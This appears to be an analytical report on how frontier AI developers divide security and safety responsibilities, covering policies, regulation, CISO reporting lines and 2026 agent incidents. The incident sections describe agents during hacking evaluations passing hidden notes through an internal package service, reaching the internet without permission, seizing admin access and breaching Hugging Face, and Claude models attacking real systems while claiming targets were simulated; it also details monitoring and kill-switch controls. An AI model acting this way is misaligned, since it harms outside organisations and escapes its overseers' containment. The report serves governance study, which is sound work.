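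The controls fill two pages of an appendix. OpenAI committed to studying how attackers might reach its models, building several layers of defence, giving employees only the access their jobs require, and having more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure. It also committed to aligning this work with general standards such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and those of the US agency NIST. The appendix covers "external and internal adversaries" but does not specify which of them the company expects to stop, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was aiming for SL2 or SL4.

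It also drops the 2023 promise that the Security team would assess and implement the controls, and does not mention a security team or a CISO. Regular internal and external assessments of the controls go to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee.

For each model at or above High, staff write a Safeguards Report that matches every plausible route to severe harm with the safeguards and security controls meant to block it. The SAG judges whether these measures are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger measures, and leadership then decides. It can also recommend longer-term investments for future models, which would be the natural way to ask for a larger security programme. The SAG oversees the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader", but OpenAI did not give the head of security an equivalent role.

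This process suits releases better than security. The SAG's listed decisions concern a proposed deployment, but a thief can take a model that the company never deploys. OpenAI described its method for security controls only as "similar". If security controls for the High level were late, training would not automatically stop under the framework. The SAG would have to raise the problem, and leadership would have to act. A halt was mandatory only at the Critical level, where OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified adequate controls.

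The framework does combine safety and security work in the tests it suggests. In OpenAI's "canary evaluations", testers give a model a simpler, easier-to-exploit version of the company's security controls. If the model cannot get past the weaker version, that is some evidence that the real controls will hold. Safety staff would normally run such a test, but security staff would have to build or at least check the weaker version. OpenAI also required safeguards against misalignment, such as limits on a model's internet access and credentials, before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. Such limits are ordinary tools of a security team.

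OpenAI began to replace these rules after about sixteen months, when it announced another rewrite of the framework in August 2026.

### Version 3.0 and the charge of loosening

By 2025, all three companies had left themselves some room to require less if competitors did. Google DeepMind's framework depended partly on what others adopted. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. It first had to rigorously confirm the release, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy let it lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

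The argument for these exceptions is that one company's precautions cannot remove a danger that a careless competitor has already created. This argument is stronger for misuse controls than for security. If a rival's model already helps people make weapons, Anthropic's classifiers prevent less harm, but anyone who stole Anthropic's weights would still gain another dangerous model, and perhaps a better one.

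Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, opens with recommendations for the whole industry and covers the company's own plans separately. According to *responsible scaling policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the announcement, Anthropic had concluded that it might be impossible to meet the higher ASL requirements alone, and cited RAND's finding that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

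Anthropic would replace some hard commitments with published goals and grade its progress publicly. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out these goals and defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models". This definition is broader than earlier versions' focus on stolen weights. The roadmap lists security, alignment, safeguards and policy as the four main areas of preparation. One early security goal was to launch "moonshots", ambitious research projects on forms of information security that no company had achieved.

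On 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had launched its planned moonshot projects. It replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the projects under way. A launch goal is useful for planning, but a company can meet it by starting work, whereas the old rule required training to stop until the protection was in place.

This also changes who decides whether the standard is met. Anthropic grades itself on roadmap goals, and a poor grade does not by itself stop anything. The new Risk Reports, which cover the dangers of all the company's deployed models and the measures against them, get more scrutiny, sometimes from outside reviewers. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It did not give the trust influence over the security budget.

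Critics can point to a pattern in the timing of these changes. Anthropic narrowed its insider rule days before ASL-3 took effect. It gave up some of its fixed commitments two weeks after reporting that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the first threshold for automating AI research. The second case is weaker evidence than it looks, because that threshold required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, would have required security against states. Anthropic could foresee that requirement but was not about to miss it that month.

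RAND supports Anthropic's reply that no single company can achieve state-proof security, but only for SL5. Nevo and colleagues did not make the same claim about SL4, which should stop the standard operations of the same state agencies. Anthropic had not published its detailed requirements for ASL-4, so it is unclear whether its old policy would have required SL4 or SL5.

Some readers also took version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would no longer pause for safety reasons. In version 3.1, the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The 2023 policy required the company to stop if a security measure was missing, while the freedom to pause leaves that decision to executives who also want to finish the model.

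### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and for the physical infrastructure they run on. In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the security rules, and Meta refused to sign.

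Under that chapter, a company must set a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its measures should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The company chooses the rest based on its models' current and expected capabilities. It must protect a model throughout its life, unless the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The Code also counts models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work as insider threats. This gives security staff formal responsibility for a danger that alignment researchers study.

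The Code is more detailed than any company policy about who should be responsible for risk in general. It divides the work into four roles:

- A board committee or an independent council oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives such as the heads of research or product own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them.
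- An internal auditor or an outside assessor checks that the system works.

The executive who monitors risk must not also run the activities that create it, such as research or product development. Companies must give everyone with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

This comes close to regulating reporting lines, but it does not prescribe one for security. The separation rule applies to the executive who monitors risk, who need not be the CISO. A company could put its CISO under the head of engineering, as Anthropic probably did, and still comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else. It could also put security under a chief risk officer or the chief executive.

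California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, and how its internal governance ensures that it carries out its own processes. The law does not set a minimum level of security or specify which executives should be responsible. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company does not follow its published security practices.

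OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Its list of security measures closely follows the Code's headings: protecting unreleased weights, restricting access through interfaces, guarding against insiders and testing the defences. OpenAI put model sandboxing under "insider threats", where the Code also covers models that might escape. The company did not state publicly which outside attackers it aimed to stop, but the published document only summarises the framework it keeps for EU purposes.

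The document divides legal responsibilities between OpenAI's US and Irish companies. The US company must comply with SB 53, and the Irish company, overseen by its own board, must comply with the EU Code. OpenAI's legal department manages updates to the framework and determines which ones the company needs. The CISO and other officers can propose changes, and important ones go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. For release decisions, the document refers to the Preparedness Framework, so the chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision.

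OpenAI designated its governance framework as the one that SB 53 requires, and described its separate Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law. California would therefore probably find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework, such as halting development at the Critical level. However, the state also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

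Outsiders soon began to check whether companies kept these published promises. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerned disclosure, not whether anyone could steal the weights. Weak security would be much harder for a watchdog to detect, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret.

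By August, OpenAI had decided that SB 53 did not cover enough. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. California had written the law's security provision mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. The proposed amendment would also require developers to contain the model itself, a duty that in most companies would fall to safety and security staff together.

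## May to November 2026: agent incidents and reorganizations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line. No outsider had stolen a model from OpenAI, and no employee had told the agents to attack another company. Security teams normally contain models during tests, and safety teams work to make models less likely to misbehave, so the incident involved the work of both.

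OpenAI's employees had seen signs of the problem three times before the break-in. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had also attacked real systems during tests. Both companies published long accounts of what had gone wrong. These accounts are better evidence than any policy of how security and safety staff worked together.

### What OpenAI's employees noticed before the break-in

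The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes. To measure the models' full ability, it left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market in a version with more safeguards. The other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, was responsible for most of the activity. Without the classifiers, containment depended mainly on two security controls, the sandboxes and the network around them.

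In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem to training runs in May. Agents that were meant to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without permission. Around then, "an internal team" saw an agent using the service for messages and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not say which team this was or what it did with the information.

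On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call response staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

The agents' traffic knocked the package service offline late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and started a rebuilt version. On 6 July, OpenAI told the service's developer about the flaw. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication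 mattered. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

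OpenAI connected the agents to Hugging Face's incident on 20 July, 23 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the internal team's observation. An alert on 19 July had led responders to files the agents had stored outside the company, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July.

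### A gap between teams or ordinary incident response

If the team that saw the agents' messages in May worked in research or safety, its warning may never have reached security. OpenAI's separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents would have made this more likely. A researcher who saw agents passing notes might have considered it odd model behaviour, and a security engineer repairing a crashed service might not have thought to ask a researcher about it. The leaders in July did not know about the message board, which fits this explanation.

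The June alert suggests a more ordinary failure. The people who investigated it found the message board themselves, but eight days later the leaders handling the next incident did not know about it. Because the alert came from a cybersecurity tool, the June responders probably belonged to the same incident-response organisation as those leaders, although OpenAI did not say so. If they did, the information was lost within security. This also happens at companies without AI agents, when one shift assumes an alert came from a test and nobody connects it with the next alert.

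People also do not need alignment expertise to see that an isolated test should not reach the internet. Security staff would normally treat unexpected movement around a network as a serious warning, whether a person or a program caused it.

Safety expertise would have been more useful on 5 July. Responders fixed the flaw that the agents had used, as they would after an attack by a human intruder. But OpenAI found that the agents that created the new message board on 8 July had been trained while the old board and the unintended internet access were available. Fixing the flaw did not change what the models had learned to do. Someone who understood their training might have predicted that they would look for another route and objected to restarting the evaluations after two days.

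Poor incident response therefore better explains the decision to let the run continue in June, while a gap between teams better explains why the July repairs dealt only with the software. Knowing which team saw the activity in May could change this assessment.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the technical report says only that they "could have". OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled those signals.

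OpenAI also had a safety tool that might have alerted security staff to the agents. Automated monitors read many models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, but OpenAI had concentrated on models that its employees used for coding. It did not run the monitors on these evaluations, which were its riskiest tests. According to OpenAI, the system it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors.

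### New rules for misalignment incidents

OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising such behaviour may require people from alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). The categories on OpenAI's website reflect some of this uncertainty. The company filed its first notice of the break-in, OpenAI (2026), under "Security" and said the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. It later filed its *Path to Astra* post under both "Safety" and "Security".

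The main organisational remedy was a protocol for misalignment incidents, meaning cases in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said the protocol would:

- define the behaviours that staff must escalate, and how urgently
- specify which teams must take part in a response
- clarify who decides to pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart

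The company had handled decisions of this kind badly in June and July. But OpenAI described the protocol mostly as future work, and did not publish the names or titles of the people who would make these decisions. It is adding the protocol to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan rather than its cybersecurity plan, which suggests that safety staff will coordinate such cases, although OpenAI has not said who owns the plan.

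OpenAI connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that notifies both security and research staff, so the teams will come together sooner when there is a problem. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting one. The most severe alerts page people at any hour and trigger the 30-minute rule, under which responders who are still in doubt should pause the activity.

The rule reverses the default that applied in June, when responders confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue. If the new rule had applied, they would have had to pause the run. However, the rule covers severe alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors, while the June alert came from a conventional security tool. Someone would still have had to recognise that the alert was severe.

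On 19 July, responders began shutting down ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the first alert. OpenAI is developing tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company and to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. Automatic shutdown would avoid a dispute between teams in the first minutes, but people would still have to agree on when to restart.

### Anthropic's incidents

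OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target.

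Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four tests came from the same outside partner. The test instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. On 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, called them a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing the targets were simulated. The second was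 a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models' statements had not justified such strong claims about their beliefs. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

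The choice of explanation affects who has to fix the problem. Security staff and the testing partner can disconnect a test from the internet, but only the people who train a model can make it less reckless. Anthropic needed both kinds of work because, although it believed proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, it could not rely on every future test being perfectly isolated.

Anthropic also said that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents. That could be true even if operational security failed, because the failure happened on a partner's systems. The statement leaves open who at Anthropic was responsible for checking those systems. The company had relied largely on the environment's settings, without a second layer of protection. Afterwards, it asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to verify the sandbox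 before each evaluation, make sure the task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and use a monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if the model breaks those limits. Anthropic would set the requirement, while the partner would provide the staff and usually stop the test.

At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training tasks as flawed, for example because a model could earn rewards by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of those warnings as false alarms, even in a process designed to review such warnings. Experts can dismiss a correct warning even when it reaches them, so alerting the right teams would not by itself have prevented OpenAI's mistake with its June alert.

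### Moving engineers into security

Anthropic had reorganised much of its work around security months before it discovered the incidents. Anthropic says that in early April its security team "proactively directed a company-wide effort" to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The team had concluded that risks were growing faster than protection, because well-resourced attackers might want to steal Mythos, employees were using many more autonomous agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

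Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The engineers reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights, and set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

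This was a very large transfer for a company that probably had little more than 100 security staff in late 2025. The security team had presumably grown by April, and not all of the 150 engineers worked on security, but the temporary help may have been about as large as the permanent team.

It is also the clearest example of a frontier developer's security team interrupting other departments' work. Anthropic did not say who approved the transfer. Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, oversaw both product engineering and security, so he may have been able to move the engineers himself. He would presumably have needed agreement from research leaders or the chief executive to move researchers. The security team could set the direction, but it probably could not have moved so many people without their managers' support.

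Despite its size, the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had focused on protecting its own systems and generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the tests. After the July incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped training in some higher-risk environments for several weeks.

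OpenAI reported that, after its incident, it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment" during its summer pause in training, at significant cost and with delays to research. It did not say how many people it moved or how many of them went to security, so the scale is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

### OpenAI puts safety under research

OpenAI changed the reporting line of its safety teams just before the agents broke into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) relayed a Wired report of 10 July about a memo from Mark Chen, now chief research officer. Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since Lilian Weng's departure, was leaving. Saachi Jain would replace him as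 interim head and report to Glaese.

OpenAI did not learn of its agents' role in the break-in until ten days after the Wired report, so the break-in cannot have caused this change. Chen said the reason was that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He also told Wired that safety should influence decisions about models and launches earlier and more directly.

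OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July, though it denied doing so. The Next Web pointed out that no single team now had a complete view of catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had already dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. It also said spreading the work out could have advantages, because a central team can become a place where people file warnings and do nothing about them, while specialists who work alongside engineers may have more influence.

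Taken together, the memo and the denial provide most of a reporting line for safety:

| Post in summer 2026 | Manager | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement capabilities | Saachi Jain | OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by The Next Web |
| Saachi Jain, interim head of Safety Systems | Mia Glaese | Chen's memo, via Wired and PYMNTS |
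| Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | Not stated; probably Mark Chen | Inference from her title and his memo |
| Head of security | Not public | None |

After July, the people whose findings could require the security team to protect a model better probably reported, through their managers, to the head of research, whose department also trains the models. Researchers could learn of a problem sooner under this arrangement, but a delay would set back the work of the same managers who heard about the problem.

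### Whether security's reporting line changed

No public source shows that OpenAI's security team moved in the reorganisation. Chen's memo, as Wired and PYMNTS described it, and the spokesperson's August statement both dealt with the safety teams. The technical report credits a group called "OpenAI Security" with identifying the account where the agents had stored stolen material, so a distinct security organisation still existed in July. The report does not name the group's head.

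The only documented reporting line, from Matt Knight to Sam Altman, ended when Knight resigned in January. Security may have stayed directly under Altman after that or moved to another executive.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a blog post that summer, *The Defender's Window*, that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. He said AI now examined almost all initial security alerts before a person saw them, while people remained responsible for the most important decisions. He advised other companies to give their security and engineering organisations enough support and resources. Brockman had recently taken charge of OpenAI's product business as well, but writing about security does not show that he managed it, and he did not mention a head of security.

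Anthropic's reporting line for security is just as uncertain. The April transfer fits the earlier evidence that security was under Patil, but it would also fit several other arrangements.

### The promised Preparedness Framework

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that most of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards as models became more capable, and not only because of the break-in. It also planned to introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. This would address a weakness of the existing framework, whose procedures mostly concern releases.

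OpenAI was still using the old version two weeks later, on 1 September, when it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful actions). Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, which are detailed arguments with evidence that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices", but it is unclear whether it meant the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

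On 29 October, OpenAI separately published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but does not set capability thresholds. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company organised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent.

The rewritten Preparedness Framework had not appeared publicly by late November, but OpenAI had begun to change its practices. The published version was therefore becoming a less reliable guide to how the company worked.

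### October and November

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a new process for employees to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). This process could help with the kind of failure that happened in May, as long as reports reach both the safety and security teams.

Four days later, a research model in training got limited access to the internet through a network configuration error. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian one, reported that another model, assigned to monitor the training, had detected the incident, and that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from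 the internet. The warning led to a halt much sooner than in the summer, but the configuration error was another security failure.

In early November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explained that every job needs Control Room's permission each time it requests output from a model. Once a monitor or a person orders a job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused. OpenAI built the control into the shared systems that run its models because research teams' code varies too much and changes too often for the control to be reliable there.

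This takes some of the power to stop work away from the research teams whose research jobs might be affected. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The approver could therefore keep a job from starting, but it is unclear whether that person works in safety, security or research.

On 18 November, OpenAI said it shifts its reliance between protections as a model develops. During training, when it knows least about the model's alignment, it depends heavily on sandboxes, monitoring and networks without live internet access. Once employees and customers use the model for practical work, alignment and controls on its behaviour become more important. Security staff are therefore most responsible for containing a model during training, well before the release decisions that the 2025 framework focuses on.

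In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the evaluators would get access to some internal models, source code and monitoring systems, and could talk to the responsible researchers and engineers. The planned assessments mainly concern alignment and monitoring, both of which METR will study in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The assessments may show whether warnings reach the right people, but the described tasks do not include testing the company's defences against theft.

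The same week, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has tested these allegations yet. If the case proceeds, the state may be able to obtain internal records, including any that show which team saw the agents' messages in May and whom it told.

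## Arguments for and against putting security under safety leadership

No public source shows that any of the five developers has put its CISO under the executive who leads safety work on its most capable models. Meta came closest, because Guy Rosen ran security and was also accountable for abuse on Facebook and its other services. Safety staff often decide when a model needs better protection, and security staff have to build it, so putting both under one manager might prevent delays and misunderstandings. But that manager would also take over a large engineering operation with many duties unrelated to dangerous models.

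### What a joint department could improve

A joint department would make one person responsible for the security that safety depends on. *The Three Lines Model in Cybersecurity Governance and Risk Management* (Bongiovanni, Slapničar and colleagues, 2024) recommends clear accountability for cybersecurity and "unequivocal authority" over decisions about it. If a developer failed to protect a dangerous model, a joint head could not blame another department for a late forecast or a shortage of engineers. Outsiders would also know whom to hold responsible. The Next Web saw this advantage in OpenAI's old Preparedness team, a named group that regulators, reporters and employees could identify as responsible after a bad decision.

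However, every company's chief executive is already in charge of both teams. A joint department gives that responsibility to someone lower down who has more time for it. This would have helped little at OpenAI in late 2024, when Altman managed the head of security himself. It could help a lot at Google DeepMind if its security staff and safety researchers have no common manager below Google's chief executive.

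A joint head could also start security work as soon as forecasts suggested that a model would need it, which matters because a security upgrade can take longer than training the model. But a company can start early without a joint head. OpenAI's 2023 framework provided for this, and Anthropic started its ASL-3 work early, though it had not finished when the standard took effect.

The Hugging Face incident supports a joint response to models that behave like intruders, since a manager who understood both security and safety might have delayed the restart of the tests. But neither of OpenAI's remedies, joint alerts and clearer decision rules, requires a common manager. A common manager also might not have stopped the suspicious run in June, which was probably a mistake within security. Having one would therefore help more with decisions that take days, such as when to restart tests, than with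 the first half hour of an emergency.

### What a safety executive would have to take on

A safety executive who took over security would also become responsible for protecting customers' data and the company's money, offices and staff, which would leave less time for testing models. Even among security chiefs, 52% of the 662 CISOs surveyed said they could no longer fully manage everything they were responsible for, according to *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026).

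A company could give the safety executive only the engineers who guard model weights and leave the rest of security elsewhere. But an attacker can reach the weights through an employee's laptop, a supplier or an office. The executive would then be responsible for the weights without controlling many of the routes to them, and the company would still have a division between teams, though in a different place.

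Security also needs authority over other engineers. A chief technology officer can order a transfer of product engineers like the one at Anthropic in April 2026, whereas a head of safety would have to ask for it. A safety executive's lack of security expertise is a smaller problem, since an experienced CISO could still run the programme under them.

The safety executive might also have little influence over budgets. TechTarget's *Why the ideal CISO reporting structure is highest level* warns companies with immature risk programmes against putting the CISO under a risk executive who is inexperienced, short of resources or too far from the leadership. At OpenAI, for example, a CISO under Saachi Jain, the head of safety, would probably have been four levels below Altman after the reorganisation in summer 2026, whereas Matt Knight had reported to Altman directly. OpenAI's safety leadership had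 also changed more often than its security leadership.

The most serious objection is that a safety executive who both set the security standard and had to meet it would be judging their own work. If a security upgrade were late, the executive could decide that the model was less dangerous than expected or that weaker controls were sufficient. Companies are tempted to relax the standard even when different executives do the two jobs, as the timing of Anthropic's change to its insider rule suggests. Separate departments protect little against this when everyone wants the same launch, but they make it more likely that someone outside security will hear about a change and object.

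### Whom CISOs report to in other industries

For the survey that Hildreth described, the security research firm IANS and the executive recruiter Artico Search questioned CISOs in many industries between April and November 2025. Of the respondents, 64% reported to IT leaders and 36% to business leaders. According to CSO Online (2026), 11% reported to the chief executive, and 5% each to the chief financial officer, the chief risk officer and legal counsel. CISOs with executive-level titles were more likely to report outside IT. In companies with revenue above $1 billion, 44% of them did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Role Reaches “Inflexion Point” With Executive-Level Titles*.

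The chief risk officer is the closest equivalent in an ordinary company to a head of AI safety. IANS's *What is the Ideal CISO Reporting Structure?* (2025) describes having the CISO report to that officer, alongside other risk executives, as an alternative to reporting to the chief executive. Only 5% of those surveyed, about 33 people, had this arrangement. The comparison is loose, because a chief risk officer usually deals with several kinds of business risk and seldom runs a research team.

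Other counts give different proportions. Of 50 cybersecurity executives interviewed by the investment firm YL Ventures, a quarter reported to a chief information officer and roughly 16% to a chief technology officer (Fortune, 2024). Material Incidents' *No. 12* examined 283 annual reports by US-listed companies and found more than 80 different reporting arrangements. The chief executive was the second most common manager. These sources cover different groups of companies, so they do not establish a trend.

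"Reporting to IT" also means something different at a frontier developer. In many companies, the chief information officer runs office software and internal networks. Ellis, a security specialist quoted in Fortune, saw "unhealthy tension" in having the CISO report to the chief information officer, because the CISO has to set rules for technology that the chief information officer doesn't control. Ellis preferred that the CISO report to the chief executive or, failing that, the chief technology officer. This objection would carry less weight at Anthropic, where the chief technology officer oversees both product engineering and computing infrastructure.

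### Whether the reporting line changes security

Security professionals have argued for years about whom a chief information security officer (CISO) should report to. In 2014, they disagreed over news that the CISO of Target, a US retailer, would report to its chief information officer (CIO). According to a post on the BreachExchange mailing list, Stephen Northcutt and Shawn Henry thought this would make the CISO less effective. John Pescatore replied that there was "zero real-world correlation" between reporting to the CIO and better or worse security.

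Little research exists to settle the matter. *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions* (Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues, 2018) linked the reporting line to security outcomes indirectly. Security staff and internal auditors had a better relationship where the CISO reported independently of IT. Companies with a better relationship between the two groups reported more weaknesses in their controls and detected more security incidents, both before and after the incidents had caused serious harm.

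These results fit the idea that independent security staff find more problems. But a company may also detect more incidents because it suffers more, and detecting one after serious harm is only a partial success. The study compared reporting lines inside and outside IT, so it does not show that a safety or risk executive would manage security better than a chief technology officer.

*Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (Gao, 2023) used quarterly data from 2016 to 2020 on companies in the S&P 1500, a US share index. The main analysis excluded the IT industry. Companies whose executives mentioned security more often in investor presentations than others in their industry did tended to have lower operating income in the next quarter. This relationship was weaker if the CISO reported outside IT.

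The estimated effect of security talk on income was -1.53 for companies whose CISO reported within IT. Reporting outside IT added 1.79, enough to cancel it, but the 95% confidence interval for the added effect only just excludes zero, running from roughly 0.02 to 3.6. Gao's data also included few suitable cases. Of the 12,979 company-quarters, about 376 (2.9%) had a CISO who reported within IT and about 234 (1.8%) had one who reported outside it. Among IT companies, which are more like frontier developers, Gao found no statistically significant effect.

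Gao did not test whether the reporting line affected the number of breaches or the size of the security budget. The statistical model controlled for permanent differences between companies and for changes that affected all companies in the same quarter, but something else, such as a new chief executive who cared about security, could still have changed both the reporting line and the results. Neither study can therefore support a causal claim. A better test would compare companies that a rule forced to change their CISO's reporting line with similar companies that the rule did not cover.

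Gao knew of only one earlier study of CISO reporting lines, by Steinbart and colleagues. Three years later, Varghese and Bui (2026), in *From Oversight to Resilience*, still described the evidence on how companies organise the CISO's role as limited. They planned to extract reporting lines from US companies' annual filings and compare them with how well the companies handled breaches, but had not yet reported results. TechTarget cites research by the consultancy Nemertes that supports having the CISO report to a top business executive rather than the chief information officer. This association has the same weakness as those in the academic studies, because companies that take security seriously may both promote the CISO and spend more on defences.

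### The three lines of defence

The three lines of defence model, common in banking, is another way to decide where security belongs. The first line runs the work and manages its risks. The second helps the first manage those risks, but also monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI developers could use the model.

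| Line | Where Schuett would put it | Safety and security work that fits |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product managers, up to the chief scientific or technology officer | Training a model to refuse requests; running access controls; responding to intrusions |
| Second | Risk management, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process | Testing for dangerous abilities; setting security standards; challenging weak safeguards |
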